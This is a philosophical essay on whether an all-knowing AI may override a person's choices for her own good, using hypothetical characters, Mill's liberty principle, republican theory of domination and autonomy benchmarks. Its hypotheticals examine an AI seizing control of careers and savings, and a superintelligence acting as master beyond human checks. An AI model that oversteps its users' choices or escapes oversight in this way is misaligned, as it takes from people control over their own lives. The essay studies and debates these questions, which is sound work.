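Some philosophers think that adding up the gains and losses is the wrong method. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, defended Mill's ban on paternalism against Gerald Dworkin, who would allow some restrictions that make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life, and Joel Feinberg, who would allow the state to interfere with choices that are not substantially voluntary. Arneson separates freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which a person has when others leave her to make her own voluntary choices about her life and to answer for the results. Seizing Ines's savings today might give her more options at 60, and so more freedom, but it would still reduce her autonomy. Protecting only calm and reasonable choices is not enough either, because spending her savings on a wrecked fishing boat in a single afternoon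 may be the most characteristic thing Ines ever does.

Jonathan Parry's *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026) offers a different ground, which is that competent people have the right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies or property. A surgeon may not operate on a woman who refuses, even if the operation would help her. Similarly, if Ines refuses to let the AI make her a nurse for her own benefit, the benefit doesn't entitle it to go ahead. This right doesn't depend on how much the AI knows, or on whether Ines has well-trained faculties or enjoys her decisions. It also explains why the AI may run Tomás's life, since he has asked it to.

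The comparison with property has a weakness. A neighbour who borrows Ines's car without asking stops her from driving it that afternoon, but if he does her a favour she has refused, it's less clear what of hers he has used. Parry's idea is that he treated her good as his to act on. People do sometimes resent this, for example when a relative tidies their desk while they're out.

A further difficulty is that benefits don't usually stop counting because someone declines them. *Paternalism and Exclusion* examines views on which a person's refusal gives others a reason to set her good aside. It finds problems whether this means that her good can't justify their act or only that it mustn't be their motive. One problem is a sudden jump in how much her good counts. Suppose Ines, after several glasses of wine, decides to swim across the harbour. On these views, if the wine has made her choice slightly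 less than voluntary, her safety counts in full as a reason to hold her back, but if one glass fewer would have left her choice voluntary, then without that glass her safety would count for nothing.

Arneson later changed his mind. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he concludes that Feinberg made the best arguments against overriding people's voluntary choices, and that their failure shows no such argument succeeds. He suggests going back to Mill's broadly utilitarian liberalism, which brings back the weighing that Arneson's earlier paper was meant to avoid.

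Cholbi thinks paternalism is a powerful objection to an act but not always a decisive one. He weighs the size of the benefit against how the act intrudes on a person's reasoning. Someone who tries to make him thrifty by refusing his birthday presents does less wrong, he says, than someone who secretly disables the advertisements on his computer. The intrusion is worse when it involves a power of reasoning more central to who the person is. On this view, the AI would need a much smaller benefit to justify locking up Ines's cigarettes than to justify choosing her trade.

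### The career and the drowning

Suppose Ines has built her boat and plans to sail it to an island on Saturday, and the AI knows that she will drown. This case differs from the choice between nursing and boat-building in both the size of the loss and how much the AI would have to interfere. Ordering her into nursing would replace her decision with the AI's for decades, whereas keeping her ashore would override one decision and let her live to make later ones and keep developing her faculties. Even someone who cared only about development and authorship would therefore have a reason to stop her.

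People also learn little of use from irreversible mistakes. If Ines picks a dull job, she can learn from it and leave, so the AI would deprive her of a useful lesson by preventing it. If she drowns, she can't use anything she learned from the mistake. If the AI has only 25 overrides, it should use most of them to prevent irreversible mistakes and few on careers.

The AI would almost never need to give up any of Ines's welfare for these goods, because it could tell her that she was going to drown. If she trusted it, she would stay ashore. Mill similarly opposed banning the sale of poisons but supported making sellers label them, since no buyer can wish not to know what is in the bottle. The difficult cases are people who hear the warning and go ahead. Some, like Conly's smokers, wish that somebody would stop them, and the AI can ask whether they want it to. Others do not want to be stopped,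 such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion knowing that she will die without it.

Parry's account seems to handle her case much better than the sum does. Most doctors would let her refuse, although her death may be the greatest loss of welfare and of later choices that she could suffer. It is harder to extend the same protection to an 18-year-old who lights his first cigarette after the AI has told him the year smoking will kill him. Someone could say that the right gives way when the stakes are high enough and the choice matters little enough to the person making it. That would easily protect Ines's career from a ten-point improvement, but it would also mean that a large enough gain can justify interference.

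The Jehovah's Witness case raises one more problem if the AI is all-knowing. She refuses blood because she believes that God forbids it, and the AI would know whether he does. If he doesn't, she is mistaken about a fact, and the AI might say that she resembles the man on Mill's unsafe bridge, because she wants to obey God and a transfusion wouldn't stop her from doing so. By the same reasoning, the AI could treat a great many people's deepest convictions as errors and override them in the name of what they really wanted. Mill's example doesn't justify this, because it assumes there is no time to warn the man. The AI has had time to tell her what it knows, and she has listened and still believes that God forbids it.

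## Could an AI be designed to preserve these goods?

If an AI's makers had designed its help around Ines's independence, it would less often have to choose between overriding her and letting her fail. Philosophers, programmers and AI companies have proposed several ways to do this, ranging from an AI that mostly asks questions to one that protects little more than people's right to move away.

### An AI that teaches

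A teaching AI does more than the adviser that only asks Ines questions. It shows her how to find out what nurses earn at fifty and points out when she has misread something, but it doesn't tell her that nursing scores 80. This protects her faculties and leaves the choice of career plainly hers, though the evidence that such teaching works is modest. In the Turkish experiment, the tutor that gave hints instead of answers kept students from doing worse in the exam but didn't help them do better.

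This design reduces Ines's welfare. If she makes 85 good decisions out of 100 by herself, the AI has to let her make the 15 bad ones, even though it knows which they are. A kind AI would make exceptions, and would certainly warn her if she were going to drown on a boat trip on Saturday. But if Ines knows that the AI never errs and always warns her of disasters, she can infer from its silence that her plan isn't disastrous. She no longer has to ask herself whether the boat is safe, because she can just mention the trip and see whether the AI warns her.

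Ordinary teaching also ends, as when a driving instructor stops once the pupil can drive. Ines will never judge as well as the AI, so it can't wait for her to catch up. It would have to settle on a level of skill that was good enough and then answer whatever she asked, after which her skill might slip. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could check in with their users from time to time, as people do with one another. An AI that chose Ines's holidays, pension and flat could ask her every year whether she wanted it to carry on. Even if she said yes every time, she would at least have decided to hand over these choices instead of drifting into it.

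### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies already write instructions of this kind. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude may write the code for someone who only wants the code, but should respond differently to someone who has said she wants to improve her skills. If somebody plans something legal that endangers only herself, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and generally to favor autonomy.

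OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revises often. Under it, OpenAI's models must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and should help people come to their own conclusions. In October 2025 OpenAI added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither company asks its models to withhold answers as a general practice. Both mostly rely on users to say that they want to learn, which helps Ines only if she thinks to say so.

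Following such instructions is harder than writing them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they thought supported people's agency. One language model wrote 500 messages for each kind, and another marked the replies by deducting points. The average score was 24% for asking clarifying questions, 34% for encouraging learning, 39% for leaving important decisions to the user and 42% for not manipulating the user's values.

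The learning score is low because the typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer, even though the simulated user in these tests had asked for guidance and had asked the model not to state the answer directly. Doing what the user wanted would also have protected her independence, so the models did not have to choose between the two.

In the tests on important decisions, the user asked the model to make a major choice for her, such as whether to quit her job, gave reasons why it should, and said she would act on the answer. Models lost points for making the choice. Average scores by developer ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's. The typical reply was hesitant but still recommended something. Ines's brother Tomás, who hates making decisions, would want the scoring reversed.

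The tests on values would have interested Mill most. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the user an unusual concern, such as a love of palindromes, and a choice between satisfying it and getting something conventional, such as more money. A good reply helped her pursue the palindromes. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on these tests, scoring 25.1%. Mill worried about neighbours who would disparage an eccentric, and an assistant that kept steering the user back to the money would also be disparaging her eccentricity, though more politely.

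Sturgeon and colleagues marked single replies, mostly from models that are now old. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in conversations of up to six turns. A language model played the users, half of whom were teenagers. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course, asks the model to choose, and then stresses that enrolment is about to close. To pass, the model has to invite the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests, not just compare the courses for them.

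Of fourteen subjects, the models did worst on learning and skill development. They behaved as the researchers hoped in 45.9% of tests on this subject, and avoided behavior the researchers considered harmful in only 16.3%. On agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. The models also supported independent reasoning less often with teenagers than with adults, although teenagers presumably need the practice more.

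These scores come from a hard test in which simulated users had instructions to push the models into failing. The researchers' experts judged the pressure significant or extreme in about 71% of the conversations they sampled. The scores therefore reflect how models behave when someone insists on getting the answer, and they probably exaggerate how often models fail with ordinary users. Outside experts agreed with the automatic marking in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But neither benchmark measured whether anyone learned anything. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes a more direct test that compares people with and without an AI over time to see whether repeated help leaves them more or less able to act alone. It also suggests comparing an AI that carries out tasks immediately with one that asks for confirmation first and one that coaches.

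AI companies have a commercial reason to be slow to build models that preserve these goods, since users who want an answer right away will be happier in the short term with a model that gives it.

### Better rules and no managers

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) proposes a different kind of restraint. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, used to think it silly that courts follow old decisions, since later judges know more. He came to respect the practice when he learned that people can plan only if they can predict what the law will do. An AI, he suggests, might help people in the same way, by giving the world better rules that are stable and simple enough to understand and use, and otherwise leaving people alone. He compares such rules to gravity, which doesn't adapt itself to individuals, so people learn how it works and use it for their own purposes.

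He wants to avoid two dangers. People who believe that help is completely reliable may stop making an effort, as some children of very rich parents do. Help can also be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect the outcome. Suppose an AI wants Ines to make at least $1,000,000 from boats in her lifetime, foresees that she will make $999,750, and gives her the missing $250. It gives her very little, but it would have given her the whole million if she had stayed in bed. A second AI that gave her $1,000,000 at the start and then left would have given her far more money but interfered less.

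| | Ines works and earns $999,750 | Ines does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The AI gives her $1,000,000 and leaves | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

Stable rules, like the second AI, protect authorship by preserving the connection between what people do and what happens to them. People also exercise their judgement when they have to work out how to use the rules. Stable rules help with experiments in living too, because Rosa's neighbours can learn more from her split year if the same rules apply to them.

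The rules need not be harsh. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a world where penalties are more proportionate to mistakes. Touching a hot stove might cause a painful blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds. An AI could make every boat unsinkable without considering Ines in particular, and she could then sail to her island on Saturday and at worst get wet.

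It's harder to write a rule for cruel marriages or wasted talents. Yudkowsky says that modern law already fails his test, because no single human mind can know all of it. A reader of his post doubted that simple rules could improve life very much, and feared that people would end up in a world effectively controlled by an alien mind. Rules that are the same for everyone also can't give Ines the gains that depend on knowing her.

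Another difficulty is that an all-knowing AI would know how each rule will affect particular people. A human legislator who cuts the tax on timber doesn't know that Ines will become a boat-builder as a result, but the AI does. If it cuts the tax to get her into the boatyard, it has chosen her career as surely as if it had ordered her there, and she is less likely to notice. It could ignore its forecasts about particular people, as a judge is supposed to ignore how much he likes the defendant. Or it could pick the rules with the best total outcome for everybody. In a country of fifty million, that total would almost never depend on what happened to Ines, so nobody could say that the AI had arranged the law around her.

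### Games and chosen difficulty

Even good rules may leave people with little they need to do. The philosopher Bernard Suits considered this problem in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he imagined a world in which machines supplied every want. He thought people there would spend their time playing games, and he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in by hand, but she accepts rules against this because without them there would be no golf. If an AI put the ball in the hole for her, she would not have played the round herself.

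Games can therefore exercise people's faculties even when nothing useful depends on the outcome. They also create real commitments to other people, which an AI's invented cases lacked. If Ines joins a racing crew and wants to give up training in February, quitting would annoy her five crewmates, so she can practise firmness by keeping a promise that matters.

The philosopher John Danaher builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that people freed from work by machines could live well by developing skills and friendships in games and virtual worlds. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that technology could remove the need for effort outside work too. If a pill keeps Ines fit, she doesn't need to exercise, and if the AI knows exactly which curtains she would like, she doesn't need to shop. One of Bostrom's remedies is artificial purpose, which means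 taking on goals that a person can reach only by her own efforts. People can also give one another such goals. If Ines's grandmother always hoped that Ines would sail the old boat round the headland, the AI can't fulfil that hope by sailing the boat itself.

Yudkowsky argues in *31 Laws of Fun* that playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story if nothing in them has lasting consequences. This seems right about a string of separate games, but less so about a chess player's forty-year career, with its rivalries and slow decline. He also thinks that a challenge feels less real when there is a way around it, even to someone who never uses it. But people who walk up mountains that have a railway to the top don't seem to mind the railway much.

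But the player must want the obstacles. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) disliked Yudkowsky's suggestion that people in a good world would make more things for themselves. She was happy to play the flute but didn't want to whittle one, and thought that in such a world she would have to become phenomenally bored before she ever played again. A reader joked that she was supposed to complete a singing quest to get access to flutes. On Suits's definition, the quest would not be a game for Alicorn, because she never agreed to the obstacle. An AI that set difficulties for Ines for her own good would have the same problem.

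Suits wondered whether people would be content with this life. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the inhabitants of his utopia decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, come to see the computers as enemies, and ban them. Ines might feel something similar about boats. Building a boat that a fisherman needs is different from building one for enjoyment when the AI already has a better one, even if the work is the same.

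### Rewarding the AI for people's power to act

All these designs require somebody to decide what kind of life is good for people, whether it is studious, sporting or governed by simple rules. Some researchers hope to avoid this by rewarding an AI for how much people can do, whatever they want to do with it. One way to measure this is "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). A person's empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between her actions and the later state of the world:

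E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = Σ p(a) · p(s|a) · log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here A is her action and S is the state that follows. The probability of each action is p(a), the probability of each state after that action is p(s|a), and the overall probability of each state is p(s). Mutual information measures, in bits, how much someone would learn about the next state by seeing her action. The maximum is over all possible choices of p(a).

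Suppose Ines can apply for any of four trades and always gets the one she applies for. Her application determines which of four outcomes occurs, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Her empowerment falls if her applications have less effect on what happens.

| Ines's situation | Her empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four trades, and she gets the one she applies for | 2 bits |
| Two trades, and she gets the one she applies for | 1 bit |
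| Two trades, and one application in ten lands her in the other one | 0.53 bits |
| Two trades, and a coin decides whatever she applies for | 0 bits |
| Four trades on paper, but the AI always makes her a nurse | 0 bits |

The last row shows why the measure is attractive. A ruler AI that always made Ines a nurse would score zero, however well it chose, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether nursing is better than boats. The measure therefore protects her freedom to act from an AI that would take it away.

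Preserving Ines's empowerment doesn't protect her judgement. Suppose she keeps all four trades open but always asks the AI what to do and follows its advice. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because it depends on the most varied use she could make of her options, not the use she actually makes. An AI could therefore keep raising everyone's empowerment while they lost the ability to decide for themselves.

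Measuring how people actually behave would not help. If Ines thinks hard and concludes that she would choose nursing every time, her actions don't vary, so they carry no information and she scores 0. She would score the full 2 bits if she picked her trade by rolling a four-sided die. Neither version of the measure distinguishes a considered choice from a careless one, because both depend only on the connection between actions and results, and people use the faculties Mill describes before they act.

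An AI that aimed only to keep people's options open would also discourage commitments. Every year Ines spends on boats makes it harder for her to become anything else, and marriage closes off many futures.

The measure also doesn't really avoid judgements of value. Choosing among 64 shades of white paint gives Ines 6 bits, three times as much as choosing among four careers. To get a sensible answer, the designers have to say which differences between states matter. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) uses a related measure, roughly how well someone could do on average across many possible goals. The choice of paint would then count for less, since few goals depend on it, but the designers would still have to choose which goals to average over.

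Other designers set such values openly. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) scores an AI's replies by adding 1.00 for each unit of support for autonomy and 0.35 for each unit of supportiveness, then subtracting 1.00 for each unit of dependency risk and 1.25 for each unit of coercion risk. Making a reply one unit more supportive therefore raises its score if support for autonomy falls by 0.3 units, but lowers it if support for autonomy falls by 0.4. The designers have decided how much of Tomás's independence the AI may give up for his comfort before they have met him.

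### Many communities and a right to leave

If people disagree about how to make that trade-off, perhaps they should live under different arrangements. Robert Nozick proposed a version of this in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He gives a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and asks whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He then describes a framework in which people set up whatever communities they like, nobody may impose their own on others, and anyone may leave. The communities needn't be liberal. One could forbid its members to drink, gamble or read novels, as long as they could move out.

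An AI's main job in such a world would be to make sure people could leave. It could stop a town from keeping its residents in, carry news between towns, and find a house and a job for anyone who wanted to move. Tomás could live in a town where the AI chose everyone's boiler and career, while Ines lived in one where it taught people, or one where it hardly spoke. This protects experiments in living on a much larger scale than Mill imagined. It also protects an important part of authorship, because people choose the rules they live under.

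Part of Nozick's case depends on ignorance. He thought people were so complicated that nobody could design the best society for them in advance, so it was better to let them try many and abandon the bad ones. Similarly, the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for a "morally exploratory world", one arranged so that better values and institutions tend to win over time, because he doubts that people today know which values are best. An AI that knew what was best for everyone could design the towns and tell people where to live. It would still be true that people differ, as Nozick's list shows, and that a town can be partly the work of those who moved there and argued over its rules.

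A right to leave can also be of little use. Ines may be free to go, but her mother, her friends and her children's school are all in the town, and she may speak only the town's language. Someone who grew up where the AI decides everything might not think of leaving, or know how to judge another place. Nozick saw that children were a difficulty, and thought they must somehow learn what other communities are like, even though their own community may not want them to.

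Leaving is easier with present AIs. Ines can change her assistant in an afternoon if several companies offer different ones. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for AI as a whole, with communities able to adapt AI systems to their own values and many legitimate centres overseeing the systems, so that no one institution decides what counts as a good life.

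### Is protecting individuality paternalistic?

Each design is open to the objection that it does what Mill opposed. If the AI makes Ines think for herself because thinking is good for her, it is steering a competent person for her own good, even if that good is independence. Alicorn complained that if people in an AI's utopia couldn't have something, they would know it was somebody's fault, because somebody had believed in certain laws of fun and programmed them in. One reader replied that Yudkowsky's laws were meant to train people to notice flaws in proposed utopias, and that nobody should have an AI enforce them. The AI should instead have a way to work out what the rules should be. This is a fair defence of the laws, but people would still have to live under whatever rules the AI worked out.

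Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They admit that this can become paternalism if a system has hidden beliefs about the good life, pushes people towards a narrow set of values and presents this as kindness. They propose "consented guidance", in which users decide what the system is for, and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces a person's goals. Under consented guidance, one person may want an AI that simply follows instructions, while another may choose one that develops her abilities over the long term or holds her to her principles.

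Letting people choose how much an AI helps them works well for adults who know what they want. If a user asks the AI to withhold answers about careers until she has thought for a week, it doesn't override her by complying, just as a trainer doesn't override a client by holding her to the early sessions she booked. This choice works less well for people whose wants the AI has already shaped. Someone who has let an AI decide everything since childhood will probably choose an AI that decides everything, so her consent is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for her.

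Mill would have dealt with this while she was a child. He thought the state should require every child to reach a certain standard of education, and proposed annual examinations, with a moderate fine for fathers whose neglect caused a child to fail. He saw no conflict with his principle, because it protects adults and a child has a claim to schooling. By the same argument, an AI could teach and question everyone in Tomás's town as well as in Ines's until they were eighteen, then do whatever they asked. Some parents would object that this turned their children against the life of the town, but Mill would reply that the children don't belong to the town.

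Defending the right to leave also requires little paternalism. An AI that stops a town from locking Ines in is protecting her from other people, which the harm principle allows. It acts paternalistically only if Tomás wants to give up his own right to leave permanently, saying he would sleep better, and it stops him. Mill thought a man should not be allowed to sell himself into slavery, and his reason would also apply to Tomás. MacAskill accepts something similar for whole societies, noting the paradox that a world may have to make a few institutions permanent so that nobody can make everything else permanent.

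No AI could be neutral between these ways of living. One that answers every question immediately will shape people differently from one that asks questions back, so whoever sets the default will influence them either way. Designs that encourage independence are therefore not the only ones open to the charge of paternalism, and the charge is strongest against designs that people can't change. If Tomás can switch a teaching AI to giving verdicts by asking once, he loses ten seconds, but a law banning the machines, like the one in Suits's story, would leave him choosing his own boiler for the rest of his life.

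Ines can change the setting too, but she may well ask the AI which setting would be best for her. Telling her would mean doing her thinking on the one question the arrangement was supposed to leave to her, while refusing would mean ignoring her request. The AI could instead describe what each setting would do, including how many of her decisions would turn out well and how good her judgement would be at sixty. Mill would have no objection to that, and Ines would still have to decide how much each of these mattered to her.

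## Are people living their own lives if the AI could step in but does not?

Suppose Ines asks the AI to leave her alone, it does, and she becomes a boat-builder. She has made her own decision and used the faculties on Mill's list, so most of the complaints against a ruler AI no longer apply. But the AI could still cancel the lease on her workshop tomorrow, and nobody could stop it. Mill said that people under an indulgent master hold their liberty only on sufferance, and such liberty may not be worth the name. If the AI is certain to rescue her from her mistakes, her choices may matter less than they seem to. She may also see little point in struggling with a question the AI can already answer.

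### A master who never gives an order

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, think that Ines is not free at all. The tradition's best-known living defender, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, told the online magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, having a master was what made a person unfree, and that their standard example was a slave with a kind and gentle master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that thinkers in this tradition always cared more about whether a person was free than about whether a particular choice was.

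Pettit's earlier book *Republicanism* (1997) says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as she judges them. A speed limit interferes with Ines's driving, but it needn't dominate her if she and other citizens can challenge it and get it changed. The Roman master dominates his slave even in a year when he gives no orders.

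The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI in 2023. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about such machines want to make them friendly, but Sparrow replies that a dog with a kind owner is still a pet, and has the run of the house only as long as the owner allows it. A friendly superintelligence would be our master in the same way, because it could interfere with us whenever it chose and we couldn't resist. He concludes that anyone who sees a real risk of creating one has a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

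Sparrow admits that an AI that would never want to harm anyone strains republican ideas, but he thinks people would still be unfree under it as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. Goldwater describes a dispute on this between Pettit and two critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. Carter and Kramer think people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with them, while Pettit thinks a person either has the status of a free person or lacks it. If there is no chance that the AI will cancel Ines's lease, Carter and Kramer would say that its power to do so does not make her less free.

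Mill's own marriage supports Pettit's view. English law in 1851 gave a husband power over his wife's person, property and freedom of action. Mill had no legal way to renounce these powers, so before he married Harriet Taylor he wrote a formal protest against them and promised never to use them. He evidently thought it wrong to have them at all, even though he was sure he would never use them.

But Harriet Taylor Mill went on thinking, writing and arguing, and Mill later called *On Liberty* their joint production. Nothing suggests that her husband's unused powers weakened her mind. Epictetus studied philosophy in Rome while he was still a slave, and Mill grants that people's capacity for public affairs could grow under a despot who held his power in reserve. By contrast, a citizen of a free republic who does whatever her favourite newspaper recommends has no master, but she neglects her mind.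 Losing freedom is therefore different from losing self-development, and the AI could cause either without the other.

Domination can still harm development indirectly. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will probably shape his conduct to suit a master who never interferes, because he expects the master to interfere otherwise. Sparrow similarly expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as cats and dogs do to the people who feed them. Pandering would gain Ines nothing with the AI we have assumed, which wants her good and sees through flattery. But to avoid shaping her conduct to suit it, she would have to believe this and know what would make it step in. If she knew only that it would step in at some point, she might avoid boats, quarrels and foreign travel to be safe.

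Even if the AI hasn't stepped in, it may have been ready to. It might have stopped Ines from becoming a smuggler, for example, but accepted her choice of boats. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons. Another man, Black, wants Jones to do it and is ready to make him if he shows signs of deciding otherwise, but never needs to. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. By the same reasoning, Ines's choice of boats would be her own even if the AI had been ready to block every alternative. This is less reassuring about a whole life, because she may eventually want something the AI would block.

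### Would it help to bind the AI?

If the AI promised never to interfere, it would still have the power to, so its promise would have the same weakness as Mill's. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He isn't sure that something with such limits on its desires would still be a genuine agent. He also doubts that anyone could impose those limits on a superintelligence, and fears that its fixed idea of our interests might be wrong. That last fear doesn't apply to an AI that knows everything. And if the AI weren't an agent, it would be odd to call it a master, just as it would be odd to say that the tide dominates Ines because she can't argue with it.

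Republican theorists usually want people to be able to check power themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works on existing institutions because people are capable enough to monitor them, contest their decisions and overrule them. People can restrict the mandate of an institution that dominates them, or replace its officials. If an AI dominates people because it is far more capable than they are, these reforms don't remove the cause, and Pettit's idea of control by contestation would probably need new theoretical work to cover the case. Taking away the AI's control of power stations and police would still help a good deal, but the AI could still influence people by knowing, for example, which true remark would change Ines's mind and which morning to make it.

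If people keep a way to stop the AI, they may face another problem. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that people can be free from domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, and that this power must also enable them to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply to this charge, which they describe as a supposed conflict between requiring the law to robustly protect each person and requiring the people, working as a team, to control the state that makes the law.

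Ines might well be nervous if her 999 neighbours controlled an AI. If a majority can tell it what to do, they can tell it to close her workshop. If they can only switch it off, they could then close the workshop themselves, but they could have done that before the AI was built. So an off switch would reduce the AI's power over Ines without giving her neighbours more power over her than they had before.

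### Choices with a safety net

Sparrow's argument seems to apply to God as well. Someone who believes in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God believes she lives under a power she can't resist, and St Paul was content to call himself Christ's slave. Believers have long argued about why such a God would let people make terrible mistakes and suffer for them, and two of the best-known modern answers appeal to self-development.

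In *Philosophy of Religion* (1963), the British philosopher John Hick says he thinks the world is a place of "soul-making", where free people grow by struggling with difficulties. He thinks sceptics misunderstand this purpose and treat God like a man building a cage for a pet, who would naturally make it as comfortable as possible. He asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could be hurt. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, a robbed bank would fill up with money again, and a falling climber would float to the ground. The laws of nature would keep changing to suit whoever was in danger, so there could be no science. Courage would have no point, and people could not form the idea of kindness, because nobody would be in need.

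The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that people have serious responsibility for one another only if they can do one another serious harm. In *The Problem of Evil*, he imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but watches his every move and steps in the moment he does anything wrong. The elder son might fairly say that his father had not really shared the work. Swinburne also rejects a milder world, in which accidents might disable people for a year or two but not for life. He calls this a "toy-world", where people's choices would make a small difference but God would still make the real choices.

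If an AI always rescued Ines when things went wrong, her choices might seem to lose their seriousness. Much depends on how complete the rescue is. Suppose she can spend a morning checking the hull before a voyage, which lowers her welfare by 2 units and makes the hull safe. If she doesn't check, there is a 1 in 20 chance of a bad leak.

| What happens if the hull leaks | Her loss if it leaks | Expected loss if she doesn't check | Is checking worth 2 units? |
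|---|---|---|---|
| She drowns | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |
| The AI saves her, but she loses the boat | 60 | 3 | Yes |
| The AI saves her and gives her a new boat | 10 | 0.5 | No |

Ines has a reason to check the boat as long as a leak would leave her more than 40 units worse off. The AI can therefore save her life without making her careless if it lets her lose the boat. Checking wastes her morning only if the AI would replace the boat too. Every rescue in Hick's imaginary world is that complete, so his example doesn't show that people must be in danger of death to have a reason to be careful. Climbers in the Alps know that a helicopter will probably come for them, but they still check their ropes because they don't want to break a leg.

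Swinburne would say that the example leaves out other people. If Ines takes her brother Tomás sailing and the AI will rescue him whatever she does, his life doesn't depend on her. That is true, but it's hard to believe she has lost much. Parents at a swimming pool still watch their children when there is a lifeguard, and they would think it mad to send the lifeguard home so that they could be more responsible. Mill also never asked for the freedom Swinburne wants for the elder son. The harm principle lets society stop one person from injuring another, so an AI that caught the boy's arm before he hit his brother would not take away any liberty Mill defended.

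### Suffering that develops nobody

The usual objection to soul-making is that much suffering doesn't make anyone better. Earp argues in *God and the problem of evil* that soul-making isn't enough to justify what innocent people suffer. A baby who dies at a week old has had no chance to grow in character, and years of pain break some people and embitter others. Hick himself says in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* that nobody can hope to state a Christian theodicy, a defence of God's goodness in the face of evil, without taking life after death seriously. An AI can't rely on an afterlife in this way, because it can't promise Ines another life if she drowns.

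Swinburne answers that victims gain something by being of use to others, as when starving people give the wealthy a chance to learn generosity. He thinks God has the right to let people suffer for others' benefit, as long as he doesn't take back more than he gave, because he is like a parent to them and has given them everything they have. *God's less social side*, a 1998 review in Times Higher Education, objects that this defence works only for readers who will admire in God what they would find horrible in human beings. An AI would have even less excuse, because people gave it its existence and it has no parental claim on them. It could hardly justify Ines's drowning to her mother by saying that it had been good for the neighbours.

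Mill rejected defences of this kind. In *Nature*, published in 1874 after his death, he accepts that good sometimes comes out of evil, but says that evil generally leads to more evil. Illness makes the body more liable to disease, poverty is "the parent of a thousand mental and moral evils", and habitual oppression lowers a person's whole character. He adds that nobody really believes natural dangers exist for our improvement, or they would think it impious to drain a marsh or put up an umbrella. He also argues that if God cares about people's virtue and not their happiness, his plan has failed just as badly, because so many people grow up in conditions that corrupt them. Mill wanted people to exercise their powers, but he didn't think they needed to suffer to do so.

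In *Theism*, another of his essays on religion, Mill adds that an all-powerful God would not need hardship to achieve anything. People use means because they can't get what they want directly. A God with unlimited power could have given people their developed abilities at a "less frightful cost", so if the creator is good, his power must be limited. Mill also says that such a creator might still have perfect knowledge.

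The AI we have assumed is rather like that. If firmness grows only with practice, the AI can't just give it to Ines and has to let her practise. So it has a better excuse for allowing some hardship than an all-powerful God would have, but only when the hardship teaches something and nothing gentler could replace it. Since the AI knows everything, it can't claim that it allowed useless suffering by mistake.

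Mill also thought that belief in a limited God was better for people's energy. A believer in such a God can see herself as a "not ineffectual auxiliary", whose work affects how things turn out. Ines's neighbours would be in this position if the AI knew exactly which houses were about to flood but had no machines to move the sandbags. They would have less thinking to do than before, but their work would clearly still have a point.

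### Working on a question that already has an answer

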